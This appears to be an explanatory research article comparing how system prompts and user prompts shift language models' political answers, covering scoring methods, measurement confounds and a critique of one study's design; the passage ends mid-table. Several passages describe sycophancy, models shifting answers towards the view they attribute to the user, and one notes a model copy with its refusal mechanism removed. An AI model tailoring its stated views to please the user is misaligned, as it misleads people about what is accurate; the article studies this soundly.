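# Inducing ideological shifts in language models: system prompts compared with user prompts

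## What system and user prompts are, and how a shift in opinion is measured

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When a person asks one whether the government should cap rents, the reply often leans to one side of politics. An instruction to reply as a socialist, a remark that the person asking votes Republican, or a few sample answers to other political questions may be enough to change the answer from yes to no. An ideological shift here means a change in a model's political answers caused by the text around the question, without any change to the model itself.

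That text can go in the system prompt or the user prompt. The system prompt comes before the conversation, usually from the developer or business deploying the model, and sets out how the model should behave throughout. The user prompt is the message the user sends, including any examples or personal details in it. Researchers disagree about which has more influence. Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, put 200 yes/no questions to a range of models and found that system prompts were largely ineffective, while sample answers in the user prompt produced clear shifts. By contrast, Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, summarises an experiment by Bućan and colleagues in which a persona in the system prompt, rather than the choice of model, determined the answer. The findings differ partly because the teams gave the models different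 text and partly because they scored the answers differently.

### How the two prompts reach the model

A model receives the system prompt and the conversation as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). A formatting rule called a chat template builds this sequence from the system prompt, then every earlier message and reply, then the newest user message, with a marker in front of each part labeling it as system, user or assistant. The template ends with the marker that opens an assistant's reply, and the model continues the text from there. The model receives the whole sequence again at every turn, so after fifty messages the sequence still includes the system prompt at the top and any opinion the user mentioned in the first message.

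In the text a model receives, a system prompt differs from a user prompt only in its position and its marker. Any other difference comes from training. Developers train models on conversations in this format, and many also train them to follow the system prompt when it conflicts with the user prompt (instruction priority).

Who writes each part of the prompt depends on how a person uses the model. On a consumer chatbot, the company writes the system prompt and the user writes only the user messages. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the Claude.ai system prompt, which includes instructions to give balanced information on political questions and avoid unsolicited opinions. Businesses and researchers who use the model through its programming interface (API) can write a different system prompt, and Anthropic notes that they may configure Claude to reflect their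 own values, within its usage policy. They can also write the earlier turns, including replies that the model never gave. For this reason, Timoneda distinguishes the model from the "AI system", which is the product made up of the model, its system prompt, filters and other software. A test of the chatbot measures this product rather than the model alone, which can be tested through the API with an empty system prompt.

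Some models have no system role. The template for Google's freely downloadable Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 model families has markers only for the user and the model. The software that runs these models generally places any system text at the top of the first user message, so comparing a system prompt with a user prompt means comparing two positions inside the same message. Bianchi and colleagues include Gemma 2 among the models they studied, but write that all of those models use both kinds of prompt.

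The invented example below shows three ways to steer a model's answer to the left on the question "Should the government limit rent increases? Answer Yes or No."

| Method | System prompt | User prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Persona instruction | "Answer as a political consultant with left-wing views." | The question |
| User's remark | Empty | "I've been a union organiser for twenty years." Then the question |
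| Few-shot examples | Empty | "Should the state own the railways? Yes. Should top earners pay less tax? No." Then the question |

A persona instruction asks the model to answer as a person with stated traits or views. The union organiser's remark is a user signal, which is information about the user's identity or opinions given without asking the model to adopt them. The railway and tax questions are few-shot examples, which are sample questions with answers placed before the real question. They don't name an ideology, so the model has to infer the pattern and apply it to rents.

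Any of these forms can go in either prompt. For example, a persona instruction can go in the user prompt, and sample answers can go in the system prompt. If an experiment changes both the form of the text and its placement at the same time, researchers cannot tell which of the two caused a shift in opinion.

If the organiser's remark pulls the answer to the left, the likely cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer towards the view it attributes to the user. Timoneda traces this tendency to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a late stage of training. Developers have people rank several answers to the same prompt, train a second model to predict those rankings, and then optimise the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. People tend to rank agreeable answers highly, so the model learns to agree as well as to be useful. With the persona instruction,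 a model that answers like a left-wing consultant is doing what it was told, so the same "Yes" is not evidence of the view it attributes to the user.

### Turning answers into a score

Most researchers use questionnaires designed for people. The most popular is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz available since 2001. It has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. The site returns an economic score from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian).

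The site does not publish its formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered it by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a linear model to the resulting scores. In their reconstruction, 18 propositions count towards the economic score, 43 towards the social score, and one, about predatory multinationals, towards neither. The economic propositions weigh more. Changing the answer to one of them from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, while the same change on a social proposition moves the social score by 0.47. A one-point economic shift can therefore come from a full reversal on a single question or from small changes on many, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

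Other questionnaires compare the model with real political actors. The German Wahl-O-Mat and the Swiss Smartvote match a respondent's answers against those of parties or candidates. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) uses 1,540 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which recorded how Democrats and Republicans answered. For each question, it computes the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution of answers and each party's. This distance is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it moves along the answer scale. The main result is the share of questions on which the model's answers are closer to those of Democrats.

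Yes/no items are simpler. Bianchi and colleagues started from a 20-question survey that Lester published in 1996, half on economic freedom and half on personal freedom, and expanded it to 100 questions on each. Every "Yes" is a point for freedom. They scored the answers in two ways. The first counts the questions on which "Yes" is more probable than "No". The second uses the probabilities that a model assigns to every possible next token before it outputs one, and averages the probability of "Yes", written p(yes), over the questions. Unlike the count, the average distinguishes a p(yes) of 0.51 from one of 0.99. These probabilities are not available for some models, including GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, so the team ran each question ten times at the highest randomness setting and used the frequency of "Yes". Ten runs give an estimate in steps of 0.1, which is coarse for a single question but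 tolerable for an average over a hundred.

In the remaining approach, the model writes freely and a judge, now usually another model, rates the text. Anthropic sent models 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair on one topic from two opposing political perspectives, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate whether the two replies were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged the other side, and whether either was a refusal. GPT-5, as a second judge, agreed with Claude's verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement among human judges in a similar exercise. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a comparable test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A model scores each reply between 0 and 1 for five faults, such as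 covering only one side or presenting a political opinion as its own. Both tests measure one-sidedness rather than position on a left–right scale, so their results cannot be compared directly with compass scores.

Free-text answers also show when a model refuses. Timoneda treats refusal as a result in itself, and counts replies that discuss the question without taking a position as refusals. A model that stops answering one group of users has changed its political behaviour, even if its other answers stay the same.

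A shift score compares two steered conditions. Bianchi and colleagues calculate it as the result under a left-wing prompt minus the result under a right-wing prompt. Here is a small invented example with four questions on economic freedom.

| Question | p(yes), left prompt | p(yes), right prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Should the state stop funding the arts? | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Should private firms run the post office? | 0.20 | 0.45 |
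| Should the minimum wage go? | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Should landlords set rents freely? | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The shift in average probability is 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25. It is negative, as expected, since a left-wing prompt should produce fewer votes for economic freedom. By the counting method, the model answers "Yes" zero times under the left prompt and twice under the right prompt, a shift of −2 out of 4. The probability of a "Yes" moved almost as much on the post office question as on the arts question, but this doesn't change the count because it never crossed 0.5.

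The score does not show where the model began. If its baseline, the average with no steering, is 0.28, then the left prompt moved it by 0.03 and the right prompt by 0.22, so nearly all of the shift is to the right. The left-minus-right difference alone is not enough to measure displacement (how far a prompt moves the model from its baseline) or proximity (how close the model ends up to the position the prompt asked for).

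### Where models stand without steering

Most models start left of centre on questionnaires. Törnberg and Schimmel tested six, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all six leaned left on all three instruments. The models stood closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57–63% of the 1,540 survey questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 questions that divide the parties most. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) placed five models on the political compass in English, Spanish and French. All fifteen positions were economically left and fourteen were socially libertarian, though the exact position varied with the language. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) found that models leaned towards left-wing parties on the Wahl-O-Mat, with the strongest lean in the larger models.

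The size of the lean is harder to determine than its direction. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) puts unsteered GPT-4.1 at −8.38 on the economic axis and −8.10 on the social axis, which is far into the left-libertarian quadrant. Debevc and colleagues give Gemma 3 12B an economic score of −2.73. Some of that gap may be a real difference between the models, but some probably comes from the method. Debevc and colleagues average over 14 languages and hundreds of prompt variants and weight every answer by its probability, which tends to draw scores towards the middle. Their smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored near the centre because its answers pointed left or right no more consistently than chance and so averaged out to about zero.

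Models also lean left in several tests that don't use a questionnaire. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examined which arguments eight models mention, put first and develop at length when they write about a controversy. All eight were left-libertarian on each measure. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), a role-play test scored from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal), seven of eight models averaged between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.81, but its answers varied so widely that this score is statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) had models, including the more recent GPT-5.6, judge politicians' social media posts. For the United States, most models favoured posts by Democrats and opposed posts by Republicans.

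The left lean fades in more concrete tasks. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire and found the usual left lean, then had nine leading models vote in 48 real Swiss referendums. Their votes clustered around the centre, and a model's questionnaire position did not predict its voting. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) had six models write about 107 issues from the 2026 Swedish election. GPT's texts were mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77 issues. Grok's mostly supported the proposition as worded on 50, but the propositions pointed in various political directions, so this does not show a left or right lean.

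Even a questionnaire with no preamble may contain clues about the user. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe the likely author of such a prompt, 94% of the replies named a researcher, a pollster or an academic, and many cited the multiple-choice format. If models adjust their answers to suit that imagined reader, the baseline used to measure steering already includes some sycophancy.

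A model expresses a view when it outputs that view under a particular prompt, and every figure above describes views in this sense. Saying that a model holds a view would imply, at least, that its answer stays the same when the wording, format and audience change. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) avoid this claim in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* by writing of opinions "manifested in" models.

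### What can pass for a shift

Scores also change for reasons that have little to do with ideology. The simplest is a tendency to answer yes. If every "Yes" on a questionnaire adds a point for freedom, a model that agrees with everything will score as strongly libertarian.

The standard way to correct for a model's habit of agreeing is to give it each statement twice, once as written and once reversed. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) did this for disputes between the United States and China. It scored both answers on one scale of stance and took their average as the model's real position, because a habit of agreeing pushes the two scores in opposite directions and cancels out. Half the difference between the scores measures the habit. Mistral agreed with statements more readily than any other model in the test, but its average was +0.045, which is effectively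 neutral. Qwen had just as strong a habit of agreeing, 0.22 on the same scale, and an average of −0.73, a real tilt towards China.

Models can also be biased towards answering "no". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) reworded classification tasks on legal texts, turning a choice between two labels, such as "Valid" and "Void", into a yes/no question. In English, answers on the "no" side rose by between 31% and 203% across five models. Four of the five also gave more "no" answers when the question began "Do you disagree", where "no" means agreement. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, and contract clauses are very different from political questions, so the percentages may not carry over. However, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* reports a similar pattern in the Swiss referendums, where two models voted No on 83–94% of proposals, at similar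 rates whether the proposal was progressive or conservative.

A model's steady preference for one answer has little effect on a shift score. If it adds 0.1 to p(yes) under both the left and right prompts, the subtraction removes it. The score becomes unreliable when the steering text itself strengthens that preference, as few-shot examples can. Bianchi and colleagues noticed that all their sample questions had the same answer for a given ideology, so a model could have produced a "left-wing" result by copying the word "Yes". They wrote an opposite version of each sample question and mixed the two kinds at random. They also inverted the test questions. In the invented example above, a real shift of −0.25 should become roughly +0.25 when every question is reworded to favor less economic freedom instead of more. If it stays at −0.25, the prompt has changed the model's preferred word but not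 its politics. In the actual experiment, the inversion produced unexpected shifts in most models.

Forced choice is a second problem. Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the compass propositions and the four possible answers without telling them to pick one. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model did so about three quarters of the time. In 95% of the invalid replies that the team checked by hand, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. Researchers usually get around this by adding a line such as "You have to pick one of the four options". The team compared forced multiple-choice answers with short opinion pieces on the same propositions. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral 7B did the same on 23 propositions. Neither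 model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. About two thirds of the changes on economic propositions were towards the right.

Those models date from 2023, and newer ones may behave differently. Debevc and colleagues had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models write an answer first and then choose the option that matched it. Their scores were 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian than with direct multiple choice. The economic shift was in the opposite direction from the older result. However, only 12 prompt variants per model were identical in the two formats, and the margins of error include zero. Both experiments show why a steering study should check its result in free text, but neither gives a constant for correcting multiple-choice scores.

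The order of the options also affects the score. According to Debevc and colleagues' reconstruction, a respondent who always picks the first option on the compass, "strongly disagree", scores 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis. A model that merely prefers the first option would therefore look authoritarian. They correct for this by reversing the order of the answers and, separately, the order of the letters or numbers attached to them, then averaging over the four combinations. A pure preference for a position or label then scores zero.

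The wording around the question can move the score by several points. Röttger and colleagues wrote ten near-identical versions of the opening line. When they changed "perspective" to "perceive", Mistral 7B went from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5) on the two axes. GPT-3.5 went from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) when the prompt told it to "state" its opinion. Each shift is about three points on the compass, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested the same ten wordings on four small open models and separated the effect of wording from that of the settings that control randomness. Wording had a strong effect, most consistently on economic scores, and the settings had very little.

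Kamal and colleagues also gave the models a little extra training, on political text in some cases and on politically neutral text in others, and collected 2,693 test results. The extra training changed the scores, but the political content of the text made no consistent difference. For Llama 3, neutral text shifted the social score significantly in all four kinds of task and political text did so in three, so a compass score can evidently change without any political input.

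*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that the test's fixed-choice format misses much of what a model would say in its own words, but defends the test as a consistent basis for large comparisons. It also cites earlier work by Rozado in which models leaned the same way on many different questionnaires. This is a fair defence of claims about which way a model leans, but it gives less support to a claim that a prompt moved a model by two points, because swapping one word for a synonym can move it as far. Averaging over many wordings helps, and large shifts are reliable even without it. Debevc and colleagues, who averaged in this way, found that a laissez-faire persona moved Gemma 3 12B from −2.73 to +6.94 on the economic axis and a Marxist persona moved it to −7.42.

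Irrelevant text can also shift a model's political opinions. In *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, D'Avenia and Basile (2025) placed the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article at the start of the user prompt and had the model write an opinion on each compass proposition. They repeated this with ten question wordings and four ways of pressing for a clear stance, producing 2,480 replies per paragraph. The paragraph about tables moved Llama 3.1 8B 1.19 points to the right on the economic axis, and those about bottles (1.07), cups (1.02) and plates (0.91) also moved it to the right. The paragraph about gospel music made the model 1.46 points more authoritarian. For comparison, the paragraph about Donald Trump moved it 5.25 points to the right, and the one about Barack Obama moved it 1.58 points to the left.

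The Llama results come from an altered copy of the model with its refusal mechanism removed, because the original took no clear stance in about 35% of its replies. When the original did take a stance, the altered copy gave the same answer 68% of the time, so it is an imperfect substitute. In Mistral 7B, the paragraphs about household objects had little effect, but some of those about music did. Both models are small, and these results don't show that a frontier model would react to a paragraph about a household object.

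The finding still affects how to interpret a steering experiment. Suppose that any added paragraph moves a model one point to the right. In a left-minus-right score, this shift cancels out because both prompts cause it. Measured against an empty baseline, however, the right-wing prompt will look one point stronger than it is and the left-wing prompt one point weaker, so a reader may conclude that the model resists moving left. A neutral prompt of about the same length as the political one controls for this, leaving political content as the only difference.

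Törnberg and Schimmel ran something close to that control. One of their preambles introduced the asker as a conservative Republican, and another, a few words longer, introduced a university researcher who audits AI. The conservative preamble cut the share of questions on which models stood closer to Democrats by 28 to 62 percentage points. The researcher preamble changed it by no more than five points in either direction, which rules out that models react this way to any introduction. This is a weaker test than it looks, though, because the models already took the default asker to be a researcher, so the preamble added little new information. A preamble about an asker with an unrelated trade, such as a plumber, would have separated the effect of extra text from the effect of politics more cleanly.

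## An experiment that found user prompts stronger

The main evidence that user prompts shift a model's ideology more than system prompts do comes from Bianchi and colleagues. They set out to measure what they call political plasticity, a model's capacity to adapt its answers to the context a user supplies. However, their system and user prompts differed in more than placement, and their check of their own questions undermines part of the result.

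### The questions

The 200 test questions derive from a 1996 essay in political philosophy, Lester's *The Political Compass and Why Libertarianism is not Right-Wing*, which ends with a 20-question quiz. Lester argued that a single line from left to right has no sensible place for people who want little state control of anything, and therefore split opinion into two axes. Bianchi and colleagues call these Personal Freedom, which covers choices about matters such as religion, sex and drugs, and Economic Freedom, which covers property choices such as taxes, trade and welfare. Lester's quiz gives a full point for each "Yes" and allows a fraction of a point for partial agreement, which resembles averaging p(yes).

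On Lester's map, the left wants choice in personal matters and state control over property, and the right wants the reverse. A left-wing prompt should therefore raise a model's Personal Freedom score and lower its Economic Freedom score.

Some of the original questions fit this scheme badly. One asks whether employers may discriminate on any basis they like. It is a personal-choice question, so a "Yes" counts towards the side of the map that Lester gives to the left, although few left-wing people would give that answer. Other questions are too extreme to separate left from right. Hardly anyone in mainstream politics thinks that all taxation should stop because it is extortion, and if a model answers "No" to that under both prompts, the question adds nothing to the shift. Lester warned that the quiz might misplace some readers, and left empirical refinements aside because the purpose was to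 explain an idea.

To expand the set from 20 questions to 200, the team had ChatGPT write new ones based on Lester's, ran them through other models, including DeepSeek and Claude, to reduce bias, and reviewed the whole set by hand. One aim was to avoid questions already in the models' training data. The team plans to release the set once a venue accepts the paper, so outsiders can't yet tell how many of the new questions share the faults of the old ones. Those faults would make the results less clear for both system and user prompts.

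### The models and the prompts

The team ran eight small models on its own machines with the program Ollama, compressed to about four bits per parameter (parameters are the numbers a model learns in training). These were TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 2 billion, a small Phi-3, and versions of Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2 and DeepSeek with 7 or 8 billion. The team used GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano through OpenAI's API. The final experiment also included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B.

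| Experiment | Political text | Where it sat | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A one-sentence role, "left" or "right" | System prompt | "Yes" means more freedom |
| 2 | The same role plus positions on nine topics | System prompt | "Yes" means more freedom |
| 3 | Four political questions with answers | User prompt | "Yes" means more freedom |
| Validation 1 | One to nine political questions with answers | User prompt | "Yes" means more freedom |
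| Validation 2 | The same examples | User prompt | "Yes" means less freedom |
| 4 | Nine political questions with answers, in six languages | User prompt | Both kinds |

Experiment 1 used five wordings of the role instruction. A typical one is "Behave as a person with a left ideology", with "right" replacing "left" for the other condition. The user prompt included an instruction to answer only "Yes" or "No" and four sample questions with answers to set the format. The sample questions were unrelated to politics (one was "Should shoes be removed when entering homes?"), and the team picked the answers at random. The test question came last, followed by "Your answer:".

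Earlier research had found that bare labels such as "left-wing" steer models inconsistently, so Experiment 2 added specific positions to the system prompt. These covered vaccine mandates, reproductive rights, immigration, gun control, same-sex marriage, the death penalty, climate change, public education and healthcare. On healthcare, the left-wing version read "Universal public healthcare is a fundamental human right", and the right-wing version described private provision as better and more efficient. The user prompt did not change.

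In Experiment 3, the team moved the political content into the user prompt. It turned the nine topics into questions and, for each test question, put four of them, with answers, where the non-political samples had been. The team mixed opposite versions of these examples at random, so a left-wing prompt might contain either "Should the death penalty be abolished completely?" with the answer "Yes" or a question about keeping the death penalty for the worst crimes with the answer "No". If the version for each topic was chosen by coin flip, about one prompt in eight would still have had four identical answers. But those answers would have been "Yes" as often as "No", so any effect of the model copying them should have averaged out over a hundred questions.

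The team made the move because people who use AI products often can't access the system prompt, and it wanted to know what these users could achieve without it. Experiment 3 is better suited to answering that question than to determining which placement is stronger.

### What moved the models

Bianchi and colleagues plot their results without tables of values, so it is safest to report them as directions and rankings. With the one-sentence role, most models changed few answers between the left and right versions, and the direction of change varied by model. GPT-4.1 changed little, like the small models, but Gemma 2, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano all moved markedly on both axes. Mistral 7B also moved, mainly on Personal Freedom.

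The nine positions made little difference. Gemma 2 and the two GPT-5 models again shifted most. The other models shifted mainly on Personal Freedom, and Mistral 7B shifted the most among them. The abstract's description of system prompts as "largely ineffective" omits the three models in which they worked.

With four example answers in the user prompt, the shifts became substantial, and in most models they were now along the Economic Freedom axis. As before, Gemma 2 and the GPT-5 models shifted the most, and on both axes. The shift grew steadily as the number of examples rose from one to nine, so the effect is unlikely to be noise. The steady increase doesn't show whether the examples changed the models' politics or only made them more likely to say "Yes".

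The two scoring methods gave different results for the most responsive models. In the first three experiments, the count of "Yes" answers shifted substantially for Gemma 2 and the GPT-5 models, but the average p(yes) moved far less. Suppose that p(yes) is 0.55 under the right-wing prompt and 0.45 under the left-wing one on 20 questions out of 100, and identical on the other 80. Twenty answers flip, but the average falls by only 0.02. For these models, p(yes) may have been close to 0.5 on many questions, so a small change was enough to flip the answer.

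### The inverted questions

The team reversed the test questions so that "Yes" meant less freedom. A genuine shift should then have changed sign, and the shifts did so in Gemma 2 and the GPT-5 models. In nearly all the other models, the shifts grew larger and went in the wrong direction.

Bianchi and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may have recognised the format from similar questionnaires in their training data, or their training may restrain them less when "Yes" is the conservative answer than when a question probes for liberal views. Neither explains the direction of the shift. A model that had memorised a questionnaire would tend to repeat the memorised answers whatever the prompt contained, which would shrink the shift. Weaker restraint would make the shift bigger without reversing it.

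A simpler possibility is that left-wing and right-wing examples differed in how they changed these models' readiness to say "Yes", whatever the question. The tendency to answer "No" that Braun documented can't produce this result alone, because it cancels out of a left-minus-right score unless it is stronger under one set of examples than the other. It is unclear why it would be, since the team had balanced the answers. Having the models choose between two labels, as in Braun's original tasks, would avoid the problem. For example, a question could ask who should run the post office and allow only "state" or "private firms" as answers.

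In most models, the large economic shift in Experiment 3 appeared when "Yes" meant freedom but did not reverse when "Yes" meant the opposite, so it is poor evidence of a change in political position. The shift held up in Gemma 2, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, the same models that had responded to the system prompt. The main contrast between ineffective system prompts and effective user prompts therefore comes mostly from models whose user-prompt results failed the team's own check.

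Experiment 4 dealt with the problem by mixing original and inverted questions and counting liberal answers instead of "Yes" answers. The team used all nine example questions and repeated the test in English, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, French and German. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano shifted noticeably on both axes in every language, but most of the other models shifted little. Llama 3.3 70B barely moved on either axis in English, even with nine political answers just before the question. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), by contrast, a persona in the system prompt explained more of the variation in the same model's answers than anything the user revealed. Bianchi and colleagues did not run Experiment 4 with a system prompt, so their best-controlled test doesn't compare the two kinds of prompt.

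Most models moved on Economic Freedom in Experiment 3, but in Experiment 4 the models outside the GPT-5 family moved mainly on Personal Freedom. The paper describes this as a continuation of earlier patterns, but it matches only the two system-prompt experiments, not Experiment 3. The nine topics can't explain the difference, since Experiments 2, 3 and 4 all used them. Economic shifts dominated only where the examples were political and every test question pointed the same way. A change in readiness to say "Yes" would distort the results most under those conditions, so it may explain the economic shifts. This explanation is tentative because Experiment 4 left out the small local models, and three of its six models were new to the study and might have behaved differently anyway.

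The results only partly fit Bianchi and colleagues' conclusion that small and older models have limited or unstable plasticity, while newer frontier models adapt reliably. Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, was the second smallest model and one of the most consistent. Llama 3.3 70B, which is 35 times larger, hardly shifted. GPT-4.1 resembled the unresponsive group, although it dates from April 2025, only four months before the versions of GPT-5 mini and nano that the team used. The claim about frontier models rests mainly on two reduced versions of one company's model, GPT-5.

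### Placement and form changed together

Even if every shift in Experiment 3 were genuine, comparing it with Experiments 1 and 2 would not show that user prompts are stronger. The system prompt always held an instruction, with or without a list of positions, and the user prompt always held example answers. The team never put the example answers in the system prompt or the role instruction in the user prompt, so the difference could come from placement, form or both.

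The form of the instruction may well matter. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan et al., 2026) found strong effects from system-prompt personas, some of which were more than 200 words long. Given only a short instruction such as "Behave as a person with a left ideology", a model has to work out what a left-wing person thinks about private roads, whereas example answers show it exactly what is scored, a "Yes" or "No" to a short question about policy.

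The non-political samples in Experiments 1 and 2 are another difference. With these samples, the model read a political role, then a format instruction, then four questions about things like shoes with arbitrary answers, and only then the test question. Since models infer patterns from few-shot examples, answers unrelated to the role may have weakened the role's effect. In Experiment 3, political answers replaced the arbitrary ones, so the switch to the user prompt also removed a possible distraction and put the political text right beside the test question.

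### Models with no system role

Two of the models complicate the comparison further. One is Gemma 2, which has no system role. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* advises developers to put system-level instructions in the first user message, and a Google employee confirmed in the forum thread *Question about Gemma2:2b system prompt template and usage in Langflow* that the 2-billion-parameter version lacks the role. Ollama's template for *codegemma:7b*, a coding model with the same turn markers, puts any system text in the user's turn, directly before the user's own words. Gemma 2 responded to the role instruction, so it evidently received it, probably in the user's turn.

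Mistral 7B works the same way. According to Mistral AI's *Tokenization*, the company's software puts the system prompt in front of a user message by default, and none of the templates for the 7B models has a marker for system text. Earlier versions attach the system prompt to the first user message and later ones to the last, which makes no difference when there is only one. The Mistral 0.3 template in Ollama's *Template* also places system text within the user's block, while the Llama 3.2 example there gives the system prompt its own header.

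Bianchi and colleagues don't discuss these templates, but judging from the documentation, the "system prompt" in Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B was the opening of the user's message. If so, Experiments 1 to 3 compared different forms of text at different points in one message, and the results from these two models can't show whether either kind of prompt outranks the other.

These were also the two local models that the team singled out for responding to the role instruction. They may have responded because it reached them as user text, which would support the view that placement matters. But Mistral 7B's answers moved mainly on Personal Freedom with the role instruction and mainly on Economic Freedom with the examples, although both arrived in the user's turn. Placement can't explain that difference, so the form of the text or its distance from the question must have influenced which answers changed.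 Two models are too few to settle this, and the other local models would need the same check before anyone could group them. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano are better counterexamples to the headline finding, because OpenAI's models do have a separate system role and these two responded to it.

### A design that would separate the two

Separating the effect of placement from the effect of form requires four conditions, with each of the two forms of text tested in both the system prompt and the user prompt. The numbers below are invented and show how many answers out of 100 differ between the left-wing and right-wing versions. One column shows the results if only form matters, and the other shows the results if only placement matters.

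| Condition | Only form matters | Only placement matters | Run by Bianchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role instruction in system prompt | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Role instruction in user prompt | 5 | 25 | No |
| Example answers in system prompt | 25 | 5 | No |
| Example answers in user prompt | 25 | 25 | Yes |

The two conditions that the team ran give 5 and 25 in both columns, so the two missing conditions are needed to distinguish the explanations. The effect of placement is the average of the two user-prompt results minus the average of the two system-prompt results. This is 15 − 15 = 0 if only form matters and 25 − 5 = 20 if only placement matters. A real result would probably fall between 0 and 20. It might also show that the effect of placement depends on form, for instance because example answers gain more than a role instruction does from being in the user prompt.

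Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, tested the placement half of this design on tasks without political content. They put a fixed block of five examples at the start or end of the system prompt or user message in ten open models. Moving the block changed the models' answers. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, moving it from the start of the user message to the start of the system prompt changed more than 20% of answers in a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, but fewer than 10% in the 70-billion-parameter version. Examples in the system prompt usually gave the most accurate answers, though the best position varied with the model and the task. If political examples behaved similarly, they would work at least as well in the system prompt as in the user prompt. However, accuracy on tasks with correct answers differs from how far a model's opinions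 move.

Comparing two of Cobbina and Zhou's positions, the very end of the system prompt and the very start of the user message, would be particularly useful in a political test. Text in either position comes at the same point in the sequence of words, and only the marker between the two prompts moves, so the comparison would remove the difference in distance from the question. The test would have to include the non-political samples in all four conditions or in none, and it would have to invert half of the test questions, as in Experiment 4. A neutral text of the same length in each position would provide a baseline, which the left-minus-right score lacks.

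The models would also need a real system role. Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B lack one, but Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* describes one, so a small Gemma model could now be included. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano would be the most informative of the original set, because they responded to both prompts and gave consistent answers when the team inverted the questions.

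## Experiments with political personas in the system prompt

System prompts shifted the political positions of only a few of the models that Bianchi and colleagues tested. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan and colleagues gave longer personas to seven commercial models, including the full-size GPT-5, and all seven shifted a long way. They put every persona in the system prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same text would have a larger or smaller effect in a user message.

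### Twelve personas and seven models

The team wrote three personas for each of four directions: economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian. The first persona in each direction is moderate and the third is radical or hardline. Each persona is 70–250 words long and addresses the model as "you" ("You believe..."), so that the model answers as that person instead of describing them. The hardline authoritarian persona includes the phrase "Order sanctified, control as salvation", and the revolutionary leftist one describes all wealth as structural theft. The team replaced the default system prompt with the persona, followed by an instruction on how to format the answer. A thirteenth condition, with no persona, served as the baseline.

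In May 2026 the team put 70 statements to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek-Chat v3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. The questionnaire follows 8values, a public online quiz, and offers five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", including a neutral one. Each of the seven models answered all 70 statements ten times in each of 13 conditions, for a total of 63,700 answers.

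The answers produce scores from 0 to 100 on four axes. The economic axis runs from pro-market (0) to left (100), the government axis from authority (0) to liberty (100), the society axis from tradition (0) to progress (100), and the diplomatic axis from nationalism (0) to internationalism (100). The team focused on the economic and society axes because earlier audits had plotted those two.

### How much the persona explains

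Bućan and colleagues summarise their results as shares of variance, a measure of how widely scores spread around their mean. Researchers can divide variance into four parts: variation associated with the prompt, variation associated with the model, an interaction that arises when models respond differently to the same prompt, and random variation between runs.

Here is an invented example with two models and two prompts, first in an extreme version and then in a mild one.

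| | Left prompt | Right prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, extreme prompts | 95 | 15 |
| Model B, extreme prompts | 85 | 5 |
| Model A, mild prompts | 60 | 50 |
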